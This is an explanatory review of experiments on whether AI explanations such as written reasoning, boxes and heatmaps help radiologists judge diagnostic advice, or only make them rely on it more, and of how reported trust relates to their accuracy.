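A radiologist could check each of those steps, but most of them repeat the written case description, so they contain little about what is visible in the images. The short answer also gave some reasons, so in this case at least, the comparison was between a brief explanation and a fuller one.

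The table shows how the three formats performed. The last two columns give the share of readings in which radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's.

| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Match when GPT-4 was right | Match when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 of 20 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
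| List of five | 13 of 20 (first item) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

*Where there is a range, the two figures are for cases with correct and incorrect explanations.*

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a clear gain over no AI. It also beat the short answer by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 (3.2 to 16.3). Radiologists in the three groups rated the support as similarly helpful, so a developer who asked them which format helped would not have found the best one. Spitzer and colleagues infer that radiologists benefited from being able to evaluate the advice rather than from liking it.

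### Where the 7.2 points came from

The comparison with the short answer matters most because it comes closest to isolating the effect of the reasoning. But GPT-4 also got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step. If every radiologist accepted its answer to that case, and none would have reached it otherwise, the better advice alone would account for 5 of the 7.2 points.

The match rates allow a closer estimate. Averaged over the cases that GPT-4 got right, radiologists agreed with it in about 89% of readings with the short answer and about 92% with reasoning. Multiplying by the share of cases it got right gives the share of all readings in which radiologist and model were both right:

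short answer: 0.75 × 0.889 = 66.7%

step-by-step reasoning: 0.80 × 0.924 = 73.9%

The difference of 7.2 points accounts for the entire reported gain. About 4.4 points come from the extra case that GPT-4 got right, and about 2.8 from radiologists agreeing with it more often when it was right. By this estimate, none of the gain comes from radiologists better handling the cases it got wrong. The split is rough, since the extra case may have been unusually easy or hard, but it suggests that better advice contributed more to the gain than better explanation.

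Spitzer and colleagues knew about this problem and have several replies. They deliberately kept the difference in answer quality because a hospital that asks a model for its reasoning would also get the better answers. That is a fair defence of advising hospitals to ask for reasoning, but it doesn't show that reading the reasoning helps.

They also adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with the short answer (1.1 to 2.5). This is their best evidence for an effect of the explanation itself. But the adjustment assumes that "correct" and "incorrect" mean much the same thing for explanations in each format, and a long chain of reasoning can go wrong in many more places than a couple of sentences can.

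A more direct check keeps only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In these cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% with no AI. The advantage of reasoning was no longer statistically significant, and the list did slightly better. The researchers reply that this check excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. Their objection is reasonable, because the percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases and scores this high left little room for improvement. The check therefore doesn't confirm the effect or rule it out.

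Other adjustments also weaken the comparison. After the researchers adjusted for decision time and for the length of the AI's output and the radiologists' answers, the advantage of reasoning over the short answer was 2.5 points. This adjustment may be too strict, because reasoning differs from a short answer partly in its length. When they instead adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, they reported a 7.0-point advantage that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (−0.9 to 14.9). But the article gives the same figures for a comparison with the control group, so at least one of the two results is probably a mistake.

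### What happened when GPT-4 was wrong

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors. It may have helped compared with the list, since radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of readings with reasoning and in 63.3% to 80.0% with the list. But radiologists who saw the full reasoning were no better at rejecting wrong advice than those who saw the short answer of a couple of sentences, who gave the wrong diagnosis in 25.0% and 30.6% of readings, or about 28% overall.

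The result may therefore reflect the harm of lists more than the benefit of reasoning. The researchers suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop looking beyond them. That can't fully explain the harm, because in three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the right diagnosis was second. The order of the list may also have mattered. The comparison is also not entirely fair, because GPT-4 erred on different cases in each format, and some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others.

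Faulty reasoning didn't put radiologists off either. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they agreed with it in 90.8% of readings if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it wasn't. Radiologists who were checking each step should have agreed less often when the reasoning was faulty. Perhaps they recognised the right diagnosis for themselves and ignored the mistakes, which would be sensible but would mean they agreed because of the diagnosis rather than the reasoning.

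GPT-4 alone, at 80%, also scored higher than every group of radiologists. The group given step-by-step reasoning could have beaten that score by keeping GPT-4's right answers and correcting a few of its wrong ones, but they rejected more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners assessed chest X-rays with AI advice and explanations that were sometimes wrong. Text explanations led to significant over-reliance, which eased when a heatmap accompanied the text. Heatmaps are not a guaranteed safeguard, though. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, on a mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues, calls transparency "necessary but not sufficient".

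### An old model

GPT-4 was more than two years old when the radiologists took part in November 2025, and language models had improved considerably by then. Spitzer and colleagues expect the gap in accuracy between prompting methods to shrink as models improve, which would make the effect of the explanation easier to isolate. They also think a list of diagnoses might work well with a more accurate model, because following its first item would rarely be a mistake.

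A better model would also shift the main benefit of explanations from helping radiologists reject wrong advice to helping them accept right advice. Suppose explanations raise agreement with right advice from 89% to 92% and cut agreement with wrong advice from 30% to 15%. If the model is right 80% of the time, the first change adds about 2.4 percentage points to accuracy and the second adds at most 3. If the model is right 95% of the time, the first adds about 2.9 points and the second less than 1.

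## The case that explanations increase reliance whether or not the advice is right

Radiologists can accept more of an AI's correct advice just by accepting more of its advice in general, without getting any better at judging it. Some researchers think that explanations such as boxes, heatmaps or written reasoning make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right, so radiologists' accuracy rises when the tool is right and may fall when it is wrong.

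A little algebra shows how easily this could pass for better judgement. Suppose a tool is right in a share q of cases, and an explanation raises the share of its advice that readers follow by δ, whether the advice is right or wrong. Suppose also that readers who reject wrong advice find the right answer themselves, while those who reject right advice don't. Accuracy then changes by

change in accuracy = qδ − (1 − q)δ = δ(2q − 1)

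If the tool is right 75% of the time and readers follow its advice 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 5 points, even though they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Following the advice more often would raise accuracy with any tool that is right more than half the time.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found this pattern outside medicine when they asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made participants more accurate, but they did so by making participants follow the AI more often whether or not it was right. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. They followed the combined advice more often when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had designed the task so that agreement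 didn't indicate whether the advice was right. Seeing the assessments conflict made no difference.

Pricing a car is not like reading a scan, and a radiologist has years of training to draw on.

### A box or a typical example

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues (2024) ran a closer test, described in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*. They recruited 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant called ChestAId, which the researchers presented as performing about as well as an expert. Six of its eight suggestions were correct.

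The physicians read a short clinical history and opened the X-ray before the advice appeared. They could then accept the suggested diagnosis, edit it or reject it. Finally, they rated the usefulness of the advice and their confidence in their own diagnosis.

The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of two kinds of explanation. One group saw a box around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw an X-ray from another patient with a typical case of the suggested disease, and a note that the tool had found the two images similar. For the smoker in the earlier example, a physician would see either a box around the spot near the first rib or another patient's X-ray with a typical nodule.

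| Advice | Explanation | Readings | Correct diagnoses | Average time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Box | 583 | 92.8% | 19.0 seconds |
| Right | Typical example | 723 | 85.3% | 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong | Box | 191 | 23.6% | 19.6 seconds |
| Wrong | Typical example | 238 | 26.1% | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians were clearly more accurate with boxes than with typical examples. The gains were largest on an X-ray with a rib fracture (64% accuracy with the box, 46% with the typical example) and on one with a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest (97% and 80%). A rib fracture can be a thin line that readers miss unless they look in exactly the right place, so the box may have helped mainly by showing them where to look.

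When the advice was wrong, about three in four diagnoses were wrong with either explanation. The 2.5-point difference between the explanations was not statistically significant, and it varied a good deal between cases. Physicians did worse with the box on four of the eight X-rays and better on the other four. On a normal X-ray that ChestAId labelled as pneumonia, they were right in 21% of readings with the box and 39% with the typical example. On the rib fracture X-ray, which ChestAId wrongly labelled as a nodule, they were right in 22% of readings with the box and 6.5% with the typical example.

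A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, runs from about 11 points worse with boxes to about 6 points better. The interval should probably be wider, because the calculation treats two readings by the same physician as unrelated. The experiment therefore can't rule out that boxes do real harm when the advice is wrong, or that they help a little.

### Stated confidence and expertise

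ChestAId also gave a confidence level for each suggestion, but this was a random number between 65% and 94%, unrelated to whether the advice was correct. It still affected how physicians responded to correct advice, in opposite ways for radiologists and other physicians.

Among the physicians who weren't radiologists, showing a box instead of a typical example made a difference only when ChestAId's stated confidence was high (80% or more), when it multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about five. Among radiologists, it made a clear difference only when the stated confidence was low, when it roughly tripled the odds. The researchers suggest that a box shown with high confidence particularly swayed the less expert physicians, while radiologists were particularly sceptical of a typical example shown with low confidence.

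Another possible reason is that the researchers, to make the simulation realistic, paired high-confidence advice with tighter boxes and textbook examples, and low-confidence advice with looser boxes and subtler examples. A radiologist given low-confidence advice might therefore have seen an example that didn't look much like the disease. She would then have been reacting to the poor example as much as to the low number, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

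Every physician in Prinster and colleagues' study saw some kind of explanation. No group saw the advice alone, so the 7.5-point gap may mean that the boxes made physicians more likely to follow correct advice, or that the typical examples made them less likely to. In Gaube and colleagues' earlier chest X-ray experiment, which did include plain advice, radiologists gained only slightly from annotations.

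Three experienced radiologists also made the explanations by hand. Their boxes were probably neater than Grad-CAM's patches, and software might put a box where it makes no anatomical sense. Three-quarters of the physicians were residents, who may be easier to sway than radiologists with decades of practice.

### Measuring "simple trust"

To find out why boxes helped, Prinster and colleagues devised a measure that they call simple trust. It combines how far a physician's final diagnosis agreed with the advice and how quickly she got there:

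simple trust = agreement with the advice (%) / time spent on the advice (seconds)

A physician who agreed completely with the advice after 10 seconds would score 10, and one who agreed completely after 40 seconds would score 2.5. Departing from the advice counts as negative agreement, so a physician who rejected it outright after 10 seconds would score −10. The researchers treat a high score as a sign that a physician relied on the advice without verifying it.

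Boxes raised this score by about 1.4 when the advice was right and 1.3 when it was wrong, and both increases were statistically significant. Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, told RSNA that radiologists and other physicians tended to trust the diagnosis more quickly when they saw a box, whether or not the advice was accurate. His colleague Chien-Ming Huang called this a double-edged sword because of the risk of over-reliance.

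The change did not appear in the physicians' own ratings. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. Radiologists did rate right advice 1.2 points more useful than wrong advice on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with a gap of only 0.4 among other physicians. So radiologists had some sense of which advice was poor, but the boxes did not sharpen that sense enough to show up in their accuracy.

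### Trust or easier checking?

"Simple trust" is an odd name for what Prinster and colleagues measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats agreement with an AI as a way to estimate reliance. The simple trust measure combines agreement with speed, so a physician can score higher just by being quicker.

How much of the increase came from speed? The averages in the table allow a rough estimate for wrong advice. Suppose that every incorrect diagnosis was the one ChestAId suggested. With typical examples, physicians then followed the wrong advice in 73.9% of readings and departed from it in 26.1%, for a net agreement of 47.8%. With boxes, the net agreement was 52.8%. Dividing by the average times gives

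typical example: 47.8 / 23.5 = 2.0

box: 52.8 / 19.6 = 2.7

If the physicians with boxes had taken 23.5 seconds like the others, they would have scored about 2.2. So about two-thirds of the increase on wrong advice comes from speed, and the rest comes from the same small difference in accuracy, which was not statistically significant. These are rough estimates, because an average of individual scores needn't match one calculated from averages.

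Physicians may also be quicker with a box because it directs the eye to one spot, while a typical example requires comparing two whole X-rays. They could check the advice equally carefully in both cases and still finish sooner with the box. Mishra and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, cite evidence that whether people can verify a claim themselves predicts reliance better than whether they get an explanation. If boxes make verification easier, faster agreement with correct advice would be a desirable result.

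However, easier checking should also have helped physicians catch wrong advice, and there is no sign that it did. With a box, they spent about 4 seconds less on wrong advice, just as they did on right advice, and were wrong about as often as without one. Perhaps looking at the marked spot isn't a good way to catch this kind of error. If a box surrounds a real shadow but the attached diagnosis is wrong, a closer look confirms only that there is a shadow. A cautious reading, which claims less than the researchers' phrase suggests, is that boxes made right advice easier to accept and all advice quicker to deal with, but didn't help physicians catch mistakes.

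### Persuasive reasoning from a language model

Written reasoning has more scope to persuade than a box on an image, because it gives grounds for a diagnosis and the box only marks a location. Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues studied this in an experiment published in *Radiology* in August 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans, with suggestions and reasons from one of two language-model set-ups.

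One set-up gave GPT-5 the clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and it got 76% of cases right. The other gave the older GPT-4o the clinical details and the images themselves, and it got 27% right. The gap can't be credited entirely to the radiologist's description, because the models also differed. The weaker set-up was useful for the experiment because it produced many wrong diagnoses with reasons attached, whereas Prinster and colleagues had only two per physician.

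*Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a blog post from the company RT Medical, describes the design in more detail. The readers first read the cases unaided. In a second session, they saw the output of one of the two set-ups, assigned at random, and chose from a list of possible diagnoses. The cases came from a weekly teaching series run by the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology, and the doctor who contributed each case supplied the correct answer.

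Song and colleagues scored the quality of each piece of reasoning. When the reasoning was better, readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). Both results fit the persuasion account, and this time the result for wrong advice was statistically significant.

To illustrate the odds ratios with invented starting rates, suppose that readers shown weaker reasoning reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 40% of incorrect ones. Better reasoning would cut the rejections to about 16% and raise the acceptances to about 53%. Over 100 cases in the set-up where 76% of suggestions are correct, readers would accept about three more correct suggestions and about three more incorrect ones. In the set-up where 27% are correct, they would accept about one more correct suggestion and ten more incorrect ones. The actual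 harm would be smaller, because some readers who reject a wrong suggestion will choose another wrong answer. Still, the example shows that the effect of better reasoning depends heavily on the model's accuracy.

AuntMinnie describes two of the cases. A 50-year-old woman had a lump in her chest wall, a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura (the lining of the lung). The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue, and its description of the mass scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the other case, a 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, an aggressive fungal infection. Three of the five readers had initially chosen a different diagnosis. The model named the infection and linked it to a ring-shaped pattern on the CT scan and to fast-growing cavities, and all five readers then chose the right diagnosis.

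The second case supports the use of explanations, because the reasoning named features that a radiologist could find on the scan. The first case is harder to interpret. The reasoning may have persuaded the readers, but a tumour on the boundary between the pleura and the chest wall might lead a reader to consider synovial sarcoma anyway. When a wrong diagnosis fits the images fairly well, a model can write a better case for it, and readers are more likely to accept it with or without the reasoning. Song and colleagues measured the quality of the reasoning rather than assigning it at random, so their odds ratio may partly reflect how plausible the wrong diagnoses were. A cleaner test would attach strong and weak reasoning to the same wrong answer.

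*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a similar result from neuroradiology, where readers deferred to GPT-4's detailed, fluent reasoning even when its recommendation was wrong. It attributes such results to people treating an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content. That would also explain why, in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, faulty reasoning didn't make radiologists less likely to agree with a correct diagnosis.

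In the Seoul study, more expert readers had about half the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), and readers who were more confident in their own view also had lower odds (0.80). In the invented example, an odds ratio of 0.54 would bring the 53% acceptance rate back down to about 38%. Song and colleagues conclude that explanations benefit readers who can appraise them critically. The argument that explanations help radiologists check the advice may therefore still hold, but only for some radiologists on some cases. The study had only ten readers, so its estimate of how much expertise helps depends on a handful of people. It also used teaching cases, which tend to be rarer and harder than a normal day's work.

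### Can a radiologist judge a single explanation?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam had already given a reason to expect problems with explanations. Two published replies summarize their argument and answer it.

Ghassemi and colleagues, as described by Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, distinguish between explaining a model's general behaviour and explaining one output. Explanations can be informative across many cases. If the heatmaps for a thousand chest X-rays keep highlighting a label in the corner of the film, the developers have a problem to fix. But a radiologist with one patient and one heatmap often can't tell whether the explanation is sensible, so she relies on intuition instead.

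Suppose the heatmap on the smoker's X-ray covers the spot near the first rib. The radiologist sees a possible nodule there and assumes the network detected one too. But the network might have responded to the edge of the rib, or to some texture that means nothing to a radiologist. She is likely to find her explanation of the heatmap convincing because she came up with it herself.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reports a further point from Ghassemi and colleagues, that an account of how a model reached its output is not a reason to believe the output. Even if a heatmap showed exactly what the network relied on, the radiologist would still have to decide whether that was good evidence of cancer.

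Hatherley and colleagues also cite evidence against taking explanations at face value. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained networks. Eiband and colleagues found in 2019 that people reported similar trust in a system whether its explanations were genuine or empty. Neither experiment tested radiologists, but both fit the idea that the presence of an explanation can matter more than its content.

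Cinà and colleagues accept that the risk in single cases is real, but say that it applies mostly to certain kinds of data, especially images. A doctor who learns that a model relied on blood glucose and body mass index can consider whether that makes sense for her patient, but she can't do the same with a pixel, which has no meaning by itself. This is a good answer for software that works from health records, but in giving it they concede most of the argument about heatmaps in radiology.

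Their other replies apply better here. Doctors already weigh conflicting test results, and an explanation can be one more piece of uncertain evidence. A radiologist who notices heatmaps in odd places can also report them, which may reveal a fault that affects many patients. On readers' biases, Cinà and colleagues draw a comparison with *p*-values, arguing that researchers often misuse them but nobody concludes that statistics should abandon significance testing. They recommend better training and interfaces, which is reasonable but makes the benefit of an explanation depend on training that a hospital may not provide.

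Hatherley and colleagues accept that most explanations only approximate what the network did, but deny that this makes them useless. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and their colleagues rely on those reasons anyway. Scientists also learn from simplified models that are strictly false. Hatherley and colleagues would therefore judge an explanation by whether people make better decisions with it.

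As evidence, they cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the same kind of AI without explanations. Senoner and colleagues report that experts given explanations followed accurate predictions more often and also overruled wrong ones more often. If explanations only made advice more persuasive, radiologists should have overruled wrong predictions less often, so this result counts directly against the persuasion account. It doesn't refute Ghassemi and colleagues on what a heatmap can reveal about a network, because a radiologist who sees the wrong part of the lung highlighted can reject the diagnosis even if she misunderstands why it was highlighted.

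## The case that reported trust and accuracy move separately

Suppose the smoker's radiologist has used the software for a year, and her hospital asks how much she trusts it on a scale from 1 to 5. She says 4. Her rating is a general opinion formed over thousands of X-rays, most of which she would have read the same way without the software. Whether it has made her more accurate depends on the few X-rays where it changed her mind, and how often the change was for the better.

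What radiologists say about a tool may be a poor guide to whether it helps them. In experiments by Spitzer and colleagues and by Prinster and colleagues, ratings stayed much the same while accuracy changed with the kind of explanation. Other researchers have found that ratings fell while accuracy rose, and that confidence rose without a clear gain in accuracy.

### Arrows on correct advice

The chest X-ray experiment discussed earlier, in which annotations helped radiologists only slightly, also recorded what participants thought of the advice. For *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight X-rays with a written diagnosis, and half of the X-rays had arrows pointing to the area behind that diagnosis.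 The researchers told about half of the physicians that the advice came from an AI system and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist. A senior radiologist had actually prepared all of the advice, and it was all correct.

After each X-ray, the physicians rated the advice from 1 to 7 on how far they agreed with it, how useful it was, how much they trusted its source and whether they would consult that source again. The researchers averaged the four ratings. They also asked the physicians how confident they were in their own diagnosis.

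| Change | Readers | Accuracy (percentage points) | Rating of the advice (1–7) | Confidence in own diagnosis (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows added | Radiologists | +3.4 | +0.11 | within 0.10 |
| Arrows added | Other physicians | +5.7* | +0.24* | within 0.10 |
| "AI" label instead of "radiologist" | Radiologists | +3.2 | +0.02 | +0.32* |
| "AI" label instead of "radiologist" | Other physicians | +4.2 | −0.04 | +0.06 |

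*An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The analysis covers six of the eight X-rays, because two had no arrows in either condition.*

The physicians who weren't radiologists were more accurate and rated the advice more highly when it came with arrows. This suggests that accuracy and ratings can improve together. Arrows made no clear difference to either among radiologists.

Radiologists were noticeably more confident in their diagnoses when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI, but they weren't clearly more accurate, and they rated the advice almost the same. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists assume an AI examines an image differently from a person, so its agreement seems like stronger confirmation.

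But this is only weak evidence that reported trust and accuracy move separately. Radiologists' accuracy was already 88% in the condition with a human label and no arrows, which left little room for improvement, and the researchers recruited 22 fewer radiologists than planned. They could easily have missed a real gain of 3 percentage points.

Another problem is that the accuracy scores really measure reliance on the advice. Because the advice was always right, the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice. Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at an X-ray would have scored 100%. The scores also overlap with the ratings, since one of the four questions was how far the physician agreed with the advice.

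The arrows may also have added less to AI advice than the table suggests. In the researchers' statistical model, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 when the advice had the human label. With the AI label the multiplier was

2.30 × 0.57 ≈ 1.3

The difference between the two multipliers was not statistically significant, but a hospital buying AI software would want to know about the second one.

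Gaube and colleagues also compared their results with an older experiment that used the same X-rays but included some wrong advice. Participants rated correct, unannotated AI advice 4.96 on average in the older experiment and 5.28 in the newer one, while ratings of advice labeled as human hardly differed (5.28 and 5.26). Physicians who had seen the AI make mistakes seem to have rated its correct advice lower as a result. Yet they often failed to reject the wrong advice, and their accuracy with correct advice did not differ significantly from the later group's (p = 0.09). The comparison is loose because the two groups were separate and tested two years apart, but physicians' lower opinion of the AI doesn't seem to have made them rely on it much less.

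### Explanations that lowered trust

Ewals and colleagues found that explanations lowered trust, although they had expected the opposite. They divided 20 radiologists, including three residents, into four groups of five. Two groups saw the AI's lung nodule findings with a list of each nodule's characteristics, and the other two saw only the findings, which the researchers called black-box output. Within each pair, one group got an introductory tutorial that explained what the tool could and couldn't do, and the other got a tutorial that also asked four questions and gave feedback on the answers. The radiologists then read seven CT scans, first alone and then with the AI.

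An 11-question test measured how well the radiologists understood the tool. Their average score rose from 5.7 before the tutorial to 8.6 after it, with no significant difference between the tutorials, and didn't improve further as they used the tool. A separate questionnaire measured trust with 12 statements such as "This model is trustworthy". The radiologists learned a good deal about the tool's strengths and weaknesses, but the tutorials made no significant difference to their trust in it.

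After the radiologists started reading scans, trust fell among those who saw the nodule characteristics (p = 0.02) but not among those with black-box output, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The list of characteristics had made the tool look inconsistent to some radiologists, who said they had noticed that nodules with the same listed size and shape received different predictions of malignancy.

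Ewals and colleagues point out that this loss of trust may have been appropriate, because the model might really have been inconsistent. But experts had supplied the lists by hand, so the network could instead have been responding to features that nobody had listed. If so, the experiment itself created the mismatch when radiologists saw similar descriptions with different predictions. The result is a warning about explanations that don't match the model's reasoning, which are a risk with real products too, but it doesn't show that accurate explanations lower trust.

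The fall in trust had no detectable effect on how radiologists used the tool. Those with explanations changed their assessments about as often as those without. However, the researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference as large as 30% against 10%, so it could have missed a smaller one. The article's abstract also reports no difference in confidence between the two kinds of output, but in some of its regression models, the kind of output affected how often radiologists' confidence changed.

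To measure accuracy, Ewals and colleagues compared the radiologists' follow-up recommendations, such as a repeat scan in three to six months, with those of two experts. The radiologists were right in 94 of 140 readings before they saw the AI's output and in 100 afterwards. They changed 12 recommendations, seven from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. A simple test on those eight changes gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the improvement might be due to chance. These figures combine all 20 radiologists, so they don't show whether the group that lost trust in the tool gained less accuracy from it than the others, as much or more.

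### Less trust and more correct answers

Reported trust and accuracy moved in opposite directions in an experiment with radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays and in some countries also report on them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of the arm and hand. Each participant received three examinations from a set of 21 and decided whether anything was abnormal, first unaided, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis and percentage confidence.

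The AI had done well in laboratory tests, but on these more realistic images it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. One of its wrong answers had a confidence score of 99.3%.

| Readings | Correct unaided | Correct after the heatmap | Correct after the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Students | 49.9% | 45.6% | 54.3% |
| Qualified radiographers | 57.4% | 57.5% | 64.9% |
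| All, when the AI was right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| All, when the AI was wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Trust fell while accuracy rose. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students' average trust rating fell from 4.1 at the start to 3.4 at the end, and the qualified radiographers' fell from 3.9 to 3.2. The fall was sensible, given how often the AI was wrong. The participants never learned the correct answers, so they must have judged the tool by whether its output looked plausible.

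They also followed the AI while trusting it less. Their accuracy rose by 13 points when the AI was right and fell by about 5 when it was wrong, as it would if they moved towards the AI's answer in both cases. A manager who saw only the falling trust scores might have concluded that the staff were ignoring the tool.

Students reported more trust in the AI during the readings than qualified radiographers did (3.5 against 3.0), and they were more likely to say that its diagnosis had changed their minds (33% against 19%). So the group with more trust relied on the tool more, even though trust and accuracy moved in opposite directions during the experiment.

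The heatmap was the only explanation in this experiment apart from the percentage, and it helped little. On examinations with a real abnormality, participants did significantly worse after seeing the heatmap than before, and recovered only after seeing the diagnosis. They answered the question about trust after both kinds of feedback, so it's impossible to tell which one lowered their trust.

Several features of the study make the size of the accuracy gain uncertain. Everyone saw the feedback in the same order and looked through all the images again before the AI's diagnosis appeared, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The scoring may account for more, because participants gave their unaided answers image by image but their final answer for the whole examination. If a fracture was visible in only one view, a correct "no" for another view could have counted as an error.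 Viewing conditions were also poor, with 43% of participants using a phone and only 3% a diagnostic workstation. In addition, 16 of the 94 participants gave no final trust rating, so the group that rated trust at the end differed slightly from the group at the start.

Group averages also don't show how trust and accuracy changed for each radiographer. The radiographers whose trust fell least may have been the ones whose accuracy improved most with the AI. If so, changes in trust would still indicate who benefited most, even though the group average was misleading. Testing this requires comparing each radiographer's change in trust with their change in accuracy.

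### Showing radiologists their own results

If radiologists' opinions of a tool don't match its performance, an obvious remedy is to show them its performance figures. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with eight practising radiologists who were looking for prostate cancer on MRI scans. The task is difficult, and radiologists often disagree on it. Biopsies supplied the correct answers.

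In the first experiment, each radiologist read 75 cases unaided, then gave a final answer after seeing the AI's diagnosis and an outline of any suspected cancer. The radiologists were right in 63.2% of readings before seeing the AI's output and 66.2% after. The AI alone was right in 69.3% of cases.

The counts show where the gain came from. There were 600 readings in all, and the radiologists changed their diagnosis in only 40 of them, or five each on average. They corrected 29 errors and introduced 11:

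change in accuracy = (29 − 11) / 600 = 3.0 percentage points

The whole benefit came from five decisions per radiologist, but the radiologists based their opinion of the tool on all 75 cases. This helps explain how trust and accuracy can move separately, since a radiologist could dislike most of what the AI showed her and still gain from the few cases where she took its advice.

The radiologists initially disagreed with the AI in 181 readings. They switched to its answer in 37 of them, and 29 of those switches were correct. They kept their own answer in the other 144 and were right only 44% of the time. Switching every time would have raised their accuracy to the AI's 69.3%.

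In the exit survey, the radiologists gave the tool an average of 3 out of 5 for trust, 3 for usefulness and 2.4 for accuracy. At least 30 days later, each radiologist returned for a second experiment, which began with a page showing their own results from the first. It listed their accuracy, sensitivity and specificity before and after seeing the AI's output, the same figures for the AI alone, and how many times they had been right to change their mind. They had to answer a question about these figures before continuing. They then read 100 cases, 50 of them repeated from the first experiment, with the AI's output visible from the start.

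On the repeated cases, the radiologists were right in 64.7% of readings, compared with 65.7% when they first used the AI on them. The difference was not statistically significant, and they were still less accurate than the AI, which scored 70.0%. Across all the cases in each experiment, their final answers matched the AI's slightly more often than before (78.4% against 75.5%). They were also slightly more confident on the repeated cases than when they had read them unaided (3.43 out of 5 against 3.34). Yet they thought less of the AI after seeing figures that favoured it on average. Their trust in it averaged 2.5, and their rating of its accuracy averaged 2.1.

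The drop in trust is weak evidence. It averaged half a point across eight people, or four points in total, and Chen and colleagues report no significance test for it. The second experiment also changed both the feedback and the timing of the AI's output, and Fogliato and colleagues' experiment suggests that the timing alone could explain the increase in agreement. Because the AI outlined suspected cancers throughout, the experiments can't show whether the outlines affected trust.

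The low ratings were also reasonable. A tool that is wrong in three cases out of ten is not very accurate, and the radiologists complained of specific faults, such as missed cancers in one region of the prostate and false alarms in healthy tissue. But they were rating the tool's accuracy, and even a mediocre tool can help with a task that radiologists also find hard, because it only has to be right in some cases where they are wrong. The radiologists may have recognised this, since they rated their likelihood of using AI in future at 3.75 out of 5.

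### What a count of trust studies can show

Researchers have studied whether explanations raise trust more often than whether they change trust and accuracy together. For *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (2024), Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues searched for studies up to March 2023 and found ten that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Of the seven that concerned medical images, four reported that explanations increased perceived trust, two found little or no effect, and one reached no clear conclusion. The reviewers judged all ten studies to have at least a moderate risk of bias.

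Four of the seven studies suggest that explanations build trust, but they measured quite different things. In one, 295 physicians in Taiwan answered a survey, and those who found an AI's results easier to understand were also more inclined to trust them. This is a correlation between two opinions, and people who like AI may simply rate it highly on both. In another, about 70% of pathology specialists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Asking people directly whether an explanation helped is likely to produce more positive answers than comparing the ratings of people who saw one with those of people who didn't.

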